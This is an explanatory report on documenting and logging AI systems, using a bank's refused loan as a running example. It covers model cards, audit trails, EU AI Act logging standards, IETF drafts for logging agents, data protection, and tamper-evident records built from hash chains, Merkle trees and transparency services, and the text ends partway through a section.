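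IBM researchers proposed *FactSheets* in 2019 to document an AI service as a customer receives it. They drew on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A *system card* describes the models and other components that form one product, although AI developers now also use the term for the long safety reports they publish with a new model. Neither document can cover what a customer does with the product afterwards, so the supplier's system card for the language model would omit the bank's own instructions.

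An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, licences and other components that went into a system. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) explains that model cards mainly document behaviour and intended use, whereas a bill of materials organises information about the supply chain. If a dataset turned out to contain faulty records, a bank with bills for all its models could quickly find which ones used it, but the bills would not show why anyone chose that dataset.

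Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, criticise datasheets, cards and FactSheets as snapshots that people typically compile by hand around the time of a release. Developers' own tools record changes continuously, including the code version and settings of each training run, but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

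### Recording approvals beside technical changes

Ojewale and colleagues propose a continuous *audit trail*, a tamper-evident series of dated entries on technical events and the decisions people made about them. One of their two invented examples is BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages while loan officers keep authority over lending. Some months after launch, a customer follows its guidance, but the underwriters say the recommended mortgage doesn't suit the customer's income and risk profile. The bank has to find out whether the assistant was working within its approved scope.

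A company that trains its own large model starts its documentation with the sources of the training data, whereas a bank starts with *base model selection*. The bank records the exact model and version, how it obtained the model, the licence terms and the supplier's documents it relied on. It also records the intended uses, the excluded uses and the project owner. In the BankGPT case, a model risk committee approves the base model and the data for further training.

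The next stage is *adaptation*. BankGPT's developers train the base model further on old customer service transcripts, so the trail has to include the version of that dataset and the permission to use it. A bank can also adapt a model without retraining it, by writing instructions or connecting it to a product catalogue. Ojewale and colleagues would also keep versions of those instructions and record who made each change and when. The designer's bank changed nothing inside the hosted language model, so the records of its instructions are the ones that matter.

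For *evaluation*, the trail holds the results, the data or scenarios used to produce them, and the limitations known at sign-off. It then records the decision to release the system, including who authorised it, for what scope and on what conditions.

At *deployment*, the entries link the approved version to the one that went live. They record the date, the group of users, the instructions and settings in use, and the people who can change the system or restore an earlier version.

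During *monitoring*, the bank adds the results of recurring checks and any incidents, recording who assessed each incident, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. Each update to the model needs a reason, a new evaluation and an approval, all linked to the version it replaces.

People make three kinds of entry themselves. An *approval* permits something, such as a wider launch. A *waiver* permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or scope. An attestation might state that the evaluation was complete. Each entry records the decision's owner, the reasons, the versions covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

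Keeping approvals in the same sequence as the technical entries helps an investigator check whether a change was authorised. Suppose the technical log shows that engineers extended BankGPT from a pilot group to all customers on 3 March. The log would look the same whether a committee had approved the extension or an engineer had changed the wrong setting. If the trail also holds an approval dated 10 March, the investigator can see that permission came a week late. If the approval covered only the pilot, the customer who complained should perhaps never have had access. In many organisations these facts are spread over training logs, configuration files and email threads, and somebody has to match them up afterwards.

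Waivers help to distinguish risks the bank accepted from risks it missed. Suppose the evaluation had not covered people with irregular incomes, and a risk manager waived that test for 90 days on condition that BankGPT referred such customers to staff. If BankGPT advised a freelancer on day 120, the waiver on file would show that the bank had known about the gap and let the waiver lapse. Without it, a reviewer could not tell from the technical entries whether the bank had ever noticed the gap.

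Annex IV is weaker on approvals. It asks for signed test reports, a description of risk management and the reasons for trade-offs, but not for a record of the individual approvals and waivers that led to a release. A bank could provide everything the annex lists and still be unable to show who agreed to extend a pilot. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a format for high-risk systems could require an approval entry before any deployment entry.

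They also built a small open-source program that records training runs, deployments and human decisions in one file, which shows that this kind of recording is technically easy. They did not test it in a working organisation, so it is unclear whether managers would write candid reasons or paste in the same sentence every time. The trail also does not show causes, so BankGPT's owners would still have to study the logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

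For a hosted model, the supplier holds part of the history. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier could publish signed references to entries in its own trail, with model versions and hashes but without the confidential contents. The designer's bank could then link its records to the supplier's, if the supplier agreed to take part.

### How complete and accurate published documents are

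Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Popular models there now almost always have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 percent of all models on the site had no card. Most models without cards are probably ones that few people use. In October 2022, fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, according to Liang and colleagues.

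Many model cards are incomplete. Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards for keywords and found a section on training in 74.3 percent of them, but one on limitations in only 17.4 percent and one on evaluation in 15.4 percent. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section and 47 percent had an evaluation section, which is still low for the sections an investigator would want most. The gap between popular and unpopular items is even wider for datasets. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) report in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* that 86.0 percent of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

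Popular models may have better cards now, although the studies measured different things. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2 percent of their 500 models. However, the safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe the tests or the conditions under which the model fails, so they were of little use to a bank. Only 21.2 percent of the models came with a policy on acceptable use, so a bank often could not learn from the card whether the developer had ruled out credit decisions.

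A completed field can also contain nothing useful. Erfan and colleagues automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Almost every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of these, or 0.22 percent, contained more than placeholder text.

The tool probably caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because *Learning From the Best* describes such a section in the card for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts text may have affected which fields appeared. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what a company would get from this tool than of what developers had written.

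Fewer studies test whether the documents are accurate. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 elements of each model's card. They found nothing about bias, risks and limitations in 96 percent of the cards. For 23 percent of the models, they could not work out which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative".

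Kadasi and colleagues then ran the models on three public datasets. Among the models whose cards reported a comparable score, about 88 percent did worse than their cards indicated. The researchers conclude that the developers overstated performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the cards rarely identified the original test data. The researchers often had to use different data from a similar field, and models commonly do worse on unfamiliar text. The result does show that a card's score is a poor guide to performance on other data. The designer's bank would need to test the language model on its own customers' statements, whatever the supplier had published.

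The best survey of disclosure for hosted models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This weakens the published results, because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being good at the task.

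The average was 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators, made several stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Some disclosures did disappear, such as AI21 Labs' training compute and energy use, which the company published in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

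A model can be available to download and still lack full information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

All these studies covered public documents. A supplier with a low score may keep excellent internal files and show them to customers under contract. A bank's own file on its scoring model may be far better than a typical model card, or it may be worse. Outsiders have no comparable figures for internal files.

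### What a system file can prove about one refusal

Even a complete and accurate file describes only how a system should behave or how it behaved on average. Suppose the designer's bank tested the language model on 400 sets of bank statements and found that 388 of the summaries were accurate. That result doesn't show whether the model summarized the designer's statements accurately.

More detailed testing helps, but only partly. Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tend to give one result for a whole test set, which can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Annex IV asks for accuracy figures for specific groups, so the bank might have to report separately on freelancers. That figure would be more relevant to the designer, but it would still be an average over many freelancers. Similarly, the section on human oversight describes what underwriters should check, not what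 the underwriter in this case checked.

The system file can show what the bank knew and accepted before release, which no log of the designer's application could. Suppose 9 of the 12 faulty summaries had counted payments that the bank itself had returned by mistake. The committee saw this result and approved the release anyway, because underwriters would compare each summary with the statements. The designer's log would show a summary with two returned payments and an underwriter who clicked "refuse". The system file would also show an investigator that the bank had seen this fault in testing and had relied on the underwriter to catch it. The complaint would then concern a risk the bank had knowingly taken, and the bank would have to explain whether its safeguard worked.

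Emails and staff memories might also show what the committee knew, so the file is not quite the only evidence of this kind. But emails get lost, and people remember differently once there is a complaint. An undated file is not much better, since the bank could have added the 9 faulty summaries after the designer complained.

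## Logging a single decision

The system file can show that the bank knew its summaries sometimes counted payments it had returned by mistake, but only the decision record can show whether that fault affected the designer. The decision record draws on the software that runs the scoring model, the software that calls the language model, and the screen where the underwriter refuses the loan. Each of these usually keeps its own log, so the bank has to make sure somebody can join the entries later.

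### The record, field by field

Suppose the bank refused the loan on 12 January. The table shows what a full record might hold, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the designer's loan | Question nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | One application number in all three logs; a number for each run of each model | Do this score and this summary belong to this applicant? |
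| Time | Score at 10:02, summary at 10:03, refusal at 10:41 | Did the underwriter have the summary before refusing? |
| Inputs and sources | About two hundred values, each with its origin | Did wrong data lower the score, and who supplied it? |
| Model versions | Scoring model 4.2; the version name the supplier returned | Which test results apply to this decision? |
| Prompt version | Version 17 of the bank's instructions for the summary | What did the bank ask the language model to look for? |
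| Retrieved documents | Six monthly statements as they stood on 12 January | What did the language model have in front of it? |
| Settings | Degree of randomness; maximum length of the answer | Could the same request have produced a different summary? |
| Raw outputs | 571; the full text the language model returned | Did a mistake start in the model or in the bank's software? |
| Thresholds | Refer to an underwriter below 600 | Why did this application need a human decision? |
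| Later processing | Software shortened the text to half a page | How did the text on the screen differ from the model's answer? |
| Final action | Refused from a named underwriter's account; notice sent on 13 January | What did the bank do, and what did it tell the applicant? |

The inputs need the most care, because software often changes them before the model runs. If the designer left "years in business" blank and the software filled in a zero, the model treated an established freelancer as a beginner. Logging only the zero would hide this, so the bank should log both the blank and the replacement. It should also log each input's source, because it can correct its own data but has to ask a credit bureau to correct the bureau's.

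The documents that the software retrieves and passes to the language model can change after the decision. Suppose the bank discovered its mistake on 20 January and removed the returned payment from the account. When the complaint arrives in March, the statements show one returned payment but the summary mentions two, so the language model seems to have invented one. A copy saved on 12 January would show that the model had summarised the statements correctly and that the account data were wrong.

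Now suppose the bank had corrected the account before the application, and the model mentioned the correction in the last sentence of its answer. The bank's software then removed that sentence when it shortened the answer to half a page. If the log holds only the text on the underwriter's screen, an investigator will probably blame the model for the omission. If the log also held the raw output, the investigator could see that the bank's software caused it.

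Thresholds and times are easy to log incorrectly. If a bank raised its cut-off from 560 to 600 on 8 January, its current policy document won't show which cut-off applied to an older application, so the bank should store the cut-off with each decision. Times should be stored with their time zones. If the supplier's log uses a time zone one hour ahead of the bank's, a summary made at 10:03 is logged as 11:03 and appears to come after the refusal at 10:41.

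The record should also include every run on the application, even those the bank discarded. If the runs are numbered consecutively, an investigator who sees run 1 followed by run 3 has a reason to ask about run 2.

### Choosing which events to log

Some events, such as a new model version or a gradual fall in average scores, don't belong to any particular application. The bank can't log everything that happens inside its systems, because logging costs money and can slow them down. Two draft standards set out how to choose what to log.

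The European draft is *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, May 2026) from CEN, one of the European standards bodies writing the technical detail for the AI Act, including for Article 12 on logging. It refers to the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international draft contains the technical specification, and the European draft ties it to the Act.

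Under both drafts, a team chooses which events to log by first listing the situations in which the system could harm someone, then working out which events would reveal them. CEN's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so discrimination by a credit model counts even though nobody is physically hurt. The bank would then choose events for each of Article 12's purposes.

The log needs *risk events*, which help show that the system may be endangering people's health, safety or rights. ISO/IEC's draft lists possible triggers, including software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and signs of bias. For the scoring model, an income pattern unlike any in the training data would be worth logging. For the language model, the bank could log every summary that mentions a payment missing from the statements.

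It also needs to identify *substantial modifications*. Under the Act's definition, which CEN uses, these are changes that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The bank should therefore log each retraining, new prompt and new cut-off, and any use of the score for another kind of loan. These entries would be important evidence in a dispute over whether an older system has changed enough to come under the Act.

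*Post-market monitoring* covers the provider's checks after launch, for which the bank could log late repayments on approved loans, successful complaints about refusals, and monthly accuracy for freelancers. *Deployer monitoring* covers daily operation, so useful events to log include outages, missing summaries, and cases where an underwriter approved an application with a low score. The bank is both provider and deployer of the scoring model, so one log can serve both purposes.

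CEN's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If an application scores below 600 and never reaches an underwriter, there is no human decision to log. The bank can catch this only if its software checks for an underwriter's decision before sending the refusal and logs that it is missing.

ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, as well as any limits that privacy or storage impose. If an investigator finds nothing in the log about corrected payments, for example, the documentation should show whether the team left them out deliberately and why. The draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and CEN's draft has a clause on continually reassessing the choice.

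Like Article 12 itself, the two drafts do little to help with an individual complaint. In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can check from the logs that the system worked as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The designer's refusal could pass that check and still rest on a wrongly returned payment. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the contents of ISO/IEC's log entries, and most of the items concern errors: error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. But the systems that handled the designer's application may have run without error. A bank that logs only risky or unusual events could therefore have very little information about an ordinary refusal. The bank should keep the full decision record for every application and use the two drafts to choose what else to log.

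Neither standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, while prEN 18229-1 had only gone out for comment. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development in July (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, but the catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 now forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. The forecast for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is two weeks later.

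According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each published standard and then submit it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act only after these steps. If CEN keeps to its forecast, the Commission will have about six months to complete them before the logging duties start on 2 December 2027. Banks should probably design their logs now and expect to adjust them.

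### Agents that call tools and delegate

An AI *agent* uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. It may call other software, known as its tools, or hand part of the work to another agent. Suppose the bank replaces its summary program with an agent that fetches the designer's statements, requests a report from a credit bureau, and has a second agent check tax returns.

The decision record now needs an entry for each step, with the tool, the request, the response, the permission the agent used and a link to the previous step. The links let an investigator see which application prompted a query to the credit bureau, and the permission shows whether the agent was allowed to open the tax returns. The record also needs the text of the delegated task, because a bad result could come from poor instructions or from the second agent's mistake.

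Two recent documents propose ways to record this. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. Each version lapses after at most six months, and the IETF allows people to cite it only as "work in progress". The IETF's page for the first version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) classed it as an individual draft. Neither document is a standard, so a supplier who relies on one to advertise compliance with an "IETF standard" for agent logs is overstating its status.

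Version 01 of Sharif's draft, from August 2026, specifies a format for log entries. Every entry must identify the agent, its software version, the session, the kind of action and the outcome. The seven kinds of action include calling a tool, receiving its response, delegating a task and escalating to a person. Each entry also refers to the previous entry and includes its *hash*, a short fingerprint of its data, so that later changes are detectable. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and the delegation entry must point to the new session.

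The most useful addition in version 01 is a timing field, which records whether the software wrote an entry before, during or after the action. In a high-risk system, an entry must exist before the agent changes external data, moves money or delegates a task, and a second entry should report the result. For example, the bank's agent would have to log its permission to delegate the tax check before the second agent started. An entry written only afterwards can't show that any permission check took place in time. The logging software fills in the timing field, so a dishonest operator could still label a late entry "before". The draft offers a timestamp from an outside authority as an option.

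The format makes the language model field optional, so a trail can comply fully without identifying the model that ran. In an entry written before an action, "success" means the agent had permission to proceed, but in an entry written afterwards it means the action worked. A count of every "success" would therefore include some actions twice and others that later failed.

The draft's section on regulation is also unreliable. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, though both are about logging. It gives August 2026 as the start of the Act's logging duties, but the EU had already postponed that date when version 01 appeared. A bank could use the format but shouldn't rely on the draft for legal advice.

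In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part. Every request carries a shared *trace identifier*, and each record refers to the event that led to it. An auditor can then assemble the chain of events from logs that different organisations hold.

The architecture has four types of record. *Interaction records* cover prompts, answers and approvals, while *action records* capture a tool call at the point where it takes effect. *Delegation records* list who gave what authority to whom, and within what limits. *Authorisation transition records* show how permissions changed over time. If an underwriter let the agent read tax returns for thirty minutes, the last type would show when the permission began and ended, so an auditor could tell whether a query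 at minute 35 was allowed.

The two drafts would record a mistaken query differently. Suppose the agent asks the credit bureau about another person with the designer's name but logs the designer's customer number. Under Sharif's format, the agent may write its own entries at the lowest levels of verification, so that false entry could be the only one. At higher levels, the draft recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Under Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the bureau would also record the request it received, under the same trace identifier, and the two records would not match.

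That makes the second approach stronger as evidence but harder to adopt. One bank can adopt Sharif's format on its own, whereas the architecture needs every service to cooperate. The architecture's example fields are placeholders, and version 00 expired on 19 November 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. For now, a bank could write its own entries in something like Sharif's format, add a trace identifier, and ask its main suppliers to store that identifier with their logs.

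### When the supplier holds the evidence

The bank has to answer the designer's complaint, but it doesn't hold all the evidence it needs to answer fully. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, which Piernot wrote with Ana Jankov in November 2026, points out this mismatch between legal duty and technical evidence. A company, its software vendor, a cloud service and the model's developer may each hold part of the history. Connections to AI services often log inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration, the thresholds or the later processing.

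The bank can fix several of these omissions itself, because it chose the prompt, the statements and the cut-off, and its own software shortened the summary. A developer who logs only the request to the supplier and the reply leaves out available material. For example, the request may contain the finished prompt but no version number, so somebody later has to work out which template produced it.

Other details exist only on the supplier's side. The supplier may add hidden instructions to every request, such as to keep financial summaries short and stress negative events. It may also filter the output, change a default setting or update the model. The bank's log could then hold identical prompts for January and March even though the service treated them differently.

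Contracts help most when the bank negotiates them before the system goes live. The bank could require the supplier to return an exact version identifier with each answer, give notice of changes, and keep its configuration records for as long as the bank may face complaints. The contract should also specify how quickly the supplier must produce those records and whether a regulator or court may see the hidden instructions. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with its suppliers on information and access.

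But if the supplier fails to keep the log it promised, the bank may win damages and still have no evidence for the designer. A small bank may also have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If the supplier rents its model from another company, that company isn't bound by these duties unless its contract with the supplier includes them. Even if the supplier does everything it promised, the version identifier is still only the supplier's statement about what it ran.

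Shared identifiers solve the narrower problem of matching records. If the bank stores the supplier's request number beside the designer's application number, the supplier can find one call among millions. In March, it could report which version and hidden instructions that call used. But the complaint arrived after two months, so if the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, the record would already be gone. An identifier also can't show that either company's entry is accurate.

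The bank should therefore ask for the version and configuration identifiers with every answer and store them immediately. The supplier can keep the text of its instructions confidential and hand it over only in a dispute. The bank still depends on the supplier for the text, but it knows which text to ask for.

### Logging and data protection

A full decision record contains a lot of personal information. Six months of bank statements may show the designer's rent, medical bills, union fees and donations to a church, although the loan decision needed almost none of this. Data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. The need to answer complaints justifies keeping evidence, but hardly justifies copying every statement into a log that a hundred engineers can read.

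The best place to start is the inputs. If the agent needs only income, regular expenses and returned payments, the software can extract those before it sends anything to the language model, which leaves less to log. This is better than deleting details only from the log, because the bank then couldn't show what the model received.

The bank can also avoid duplicating the statements, which its account system already holds, by storing a reference and a hash in the decision record. An investigator could later retrieve the statements and check them against the hash. This works only if the account system keeps old versions. If it overwrote the returned payment on 20 January, the investigator could tell from the hash that the statements had changed, but would need a copy of the original entry to see how.

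Sharif's draft goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit trail, replacing them with hashes, so the trail alone could not show what the summary contained about the designer. A company that wants the raw data has to keep it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number. This is sensible, but that system then holds the evidence the bank needs most, and the bank has to protect it as carefully as the trail.

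Hashing doesn't make data anonymous either. Someone with access to the trail could hash every possible credit score and see which one matches the designer's entry. The draft's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original content is broadly right for a long, unpredictable document, but not for a credit score. A bank should therefore assume that hashes of personal data may still be personal data.

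Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that linking logs through a shared identifier also lets the services that see it connect a person's activities. A credit bureau and a tax service that see the same identifier could each learn that the designer had applied for a loan. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it. Both options protect the designer's privacy but make the records harder to match, especially if the bank loses the key or the list that connects the identifiers.

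Limiting access to logs reduces the harm without destroying evidence. Engineers who investigate an outage need times, versions and error codes, but seldom need to see a customer's statements. Complaint handlers need the contents of one case. Under ISO/IEC's draft, as VDE summarises it, an organisation must set rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and may share them with an outside party only if that party can store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them.

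Retention is harder to settle because fields become useless at different times. Temporary server data may be worthless after a few weeks, while the inputs and the score may matter for years. CEN's draft sensibly links retention to harm. Where the harm is irreversible, logs must last until people can identify it and trace its cause. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, which exceeds the AI Act's six-month minimum but would be too short for an American consumer lender that must keep the information behind a refusal for 25 months. A bank should set and justify a period for each group of fields rather than delete the whole record on one date.

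The bank wants the supplier to keep records for a long time as evidence, but to delete the designer's statements quickly for privacy. The two companies can therefore divide the record. The bank keeps the prompt and the answer, and the supplier keeps the request number, version, settings and hidden instructions, none of which need to include the statements.

The designer may also ask the bank to erase the data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, except for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims, so the bank could probably keep the record while the complaint is open. It should suspend automatic deletion as soon as a complaint arrives and ask the supplier to do the same.

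Once no exception applies, the bank must delete the contents, including the copies in separate systems. In Sharif's format, a "tombstone" replaces the deleted entry and keeps its number, time and type of action, along with the date and reason for the deletion. An auditor could then tell a documented deletion from a missing entry. The bank could no longer use that entry to reconstruct the refusal, and the deletion would be incomplete if the tombstone kept a hash of the credit score.

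## Making records tamper-evident

A decision record is good evidence only if nobody changed it after the complaint. Suppose the language model's summary listed two returned payments and included a note that the bank had reversed one as its own mistake, but the underwriter overlooked the note. When the complaint arrives in March, an employee with access to the database could delete the note. The underwriter would then appear to have acted reasonably on a poor summary. Access controls make this harder, but somebody always has administrator rights. A *tamper-evident* record lets others detect such a change later, even if nothing prevented it.

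### Hashes, signatures and chains

The basic tool is the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns anything from a credit score to a thousand-page file into a 32-byte hash. Anyone can compute it, and the same data always give the same hash, but removing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a *collision*, meaning two inputs with the same hash.

A hash stored beside a record gives little protection, because an employee who edits the record can also compute a new hash. To create a *digital signature*, the logging system signs the hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. An employee without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the edited version.

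Signatures on separate records still don't reveal that somebody removed a whole record. A *hash chain* deals with this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(r_i || h_(i-1))

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the system uses an agreed starting value such as a row of zeros.

The table shows three records from the designer's application after an employee deleted "one reversed as a bank error" from the second. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

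| Record | Content now in the database | Stored hash | Hash the checker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 571 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Summary: two returned payments | c07e | 51bd |
| 3 | Underwriter refused the loan | 8e24 | d916 |

Record 1 passes. Record 2 gives 51bd instead of c07e. The checker carries 51bd forward, so record 3 fails too, although nobody edited it. To locate the edit, the checker can recompute record 3 with the stored c07e. That gives 8e24, so record 3 is unchanged and the edit is in record 2. The checker can't tell from the hashes which words are missing.

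A more careful employee would also overwrite c07e with 51bd and 8e24 with d916. All three records would then pass a check that used only the database. If the system signs each hash, the employee would also need the private key. Without signatures, only someone who had kept a copy of 8e24 could detect the edit. Someone would also need that copy to detect that the employee had cut off the end of the log, since the remaining records still form a valid chain.

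The saved final hash protects every record before it, however long the log is, because anyone who produced a different sequence of records with the same final hash would have found a hash collision. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) sets out this argument formally.

### Checking one record among 100,000

Checking a single record in a hash chain is awkward. If the designer's refusal is record 40,000 in a log of 100,000, an investigator needs the 60,000 later records to recompute the final hash.

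A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. The software hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, remains. An *inclusion proof* is the list of hashes somebody needs to get from one record to the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven records. To check the fourth record, the investigator hashes it and needs just three other hashes:

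1. The hash of the third record, which is its neighbour.
2. The hash that covers the first two records.
3. The hash that covers the last three.

The investigator combines them in that order and compares the result with the root. If the two match, the record was in the tree.

Each extra level doubles the number of records a tree can hold. Seventeen levels hold 131,072 records, so a proof for one record among 100,000 needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with SHA-256. The proof includes other customers' records only as hashes, so the bank can show that the designer's entry was in the log without handing over anyone else's.

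An investigator can use a *consistency proof* to check that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues show this with four hashes for a log that grew from three records to seven. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

### When the operator holds both the log and the key

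All of this works against an employee without the private key, but the bank itself has both the log and the key. It can edit the summary, then recompute every later hash and sign the new versions in seconds. Kao's proof that nobody can forge an entry doesn't apply here, because it assumes the attacker lacks the key.

The bank could also keep two logs and show its supervisor the one with the full summary and the designer's lawyer the edited one. Both would have valid signatures, and neither reader would notice the difference unless they compared roots. Engineers call this *forking* or *equivocation*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design has this weakness and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

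Giving the key to the bank's security department would stop the lending team from rewriting the log alone, but it wouldn't help much if senior management wanted the record changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that an append-only log, to which people can only add entries, still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. In *aiAuthZ*, a design for a gateway that checks AI agents' requests, Kodathala (2026) concedes that a complete rewrite of the gateway's audit database is detectable only if somebody outside holds the latest hash.

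### Outside witnesses

The remedy is for the bank to regularly give the root to a witness it doesn't control. The bank needs to send only 32 bytes, so the witness learns nothing about its customers. If the witness received the root on the evening of 12 January, the bank can't change the designer's record in March without producing a root that differs from the witness's copy.

The witness protects only the records the bank logged before sending its latest root. With one root a day, a dishonest employee has until the evening to alter that morning's records. This is probably acceptable for loans, because complaints usually arrive weeks later, but a company whose disputes begin within minutes would have to send roots more often.

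The simplest witness is a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time, proving that the root existed by then. But the bank could have two conflicting roots timestamped on the same evening and decide later which to show. An authority that only signs what it receives gives no warning of this.

A *transparency service* also keeps an ordered record of everything it accepts and lets others inspect it. In June 2026, the IETF published a general design for such services, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines three main roles. An *issuer*, such as the bank, signs a statement. The transparency service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and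 returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. A *relying party*, such as an auditor, checks the receipt without needing to contact the service.

The design requires the service to give everyone the same sequence of statements. If the bank registers two different roots for 12 January, anyone who reads its entries can see both. Auditors with access can also replay the whole log and check that the service followed its rules. The service might be dishonest, so an issuer can register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each.

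SCITT has reached the IETF's standards track as a Proposed Standard, unlike the two drafts on agent logs that the bank might consult. It was written for software supply chains, but Birkholz and colleagues state that it also suits other kinds of statement. Microsoft describes its own transparency service with signed statements, an append-only log and receipts. Work on AI decisions is at an earlier stage. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 related documents, including a draft on receipts for agent sessions.

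*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes using the design for agents' payments, trades and credit decisions. It was an individual draft from a company called VERIDIC, and the April version expired on 15 October. According to the draft, its guarantees are void if the agent's operator also runs the transparency service. If the two are separate but collude, they can still fabricate or suppress evidence. A bank that buys "independent" log storage should therefore ask who owns the storage company and who else holds copies of the receipts.

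A public blockchain is another possible witness. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that groups an agent's actions into batches and publishes one root per batch. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, cost $2.30. In tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. That result follows largely from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the software works.

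They recommend a blockchain only where the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor. A bank already has a supervisor and outside auditors, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could also print the day's root on each refusal letter, which would make the designer a witness too at almost no cost.

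### Answering before the record is safe

A log can also lose records by accident. When software writes a record, the operating system often holds it in memory before putting it on disk. If the power fails in between, the record is lost.

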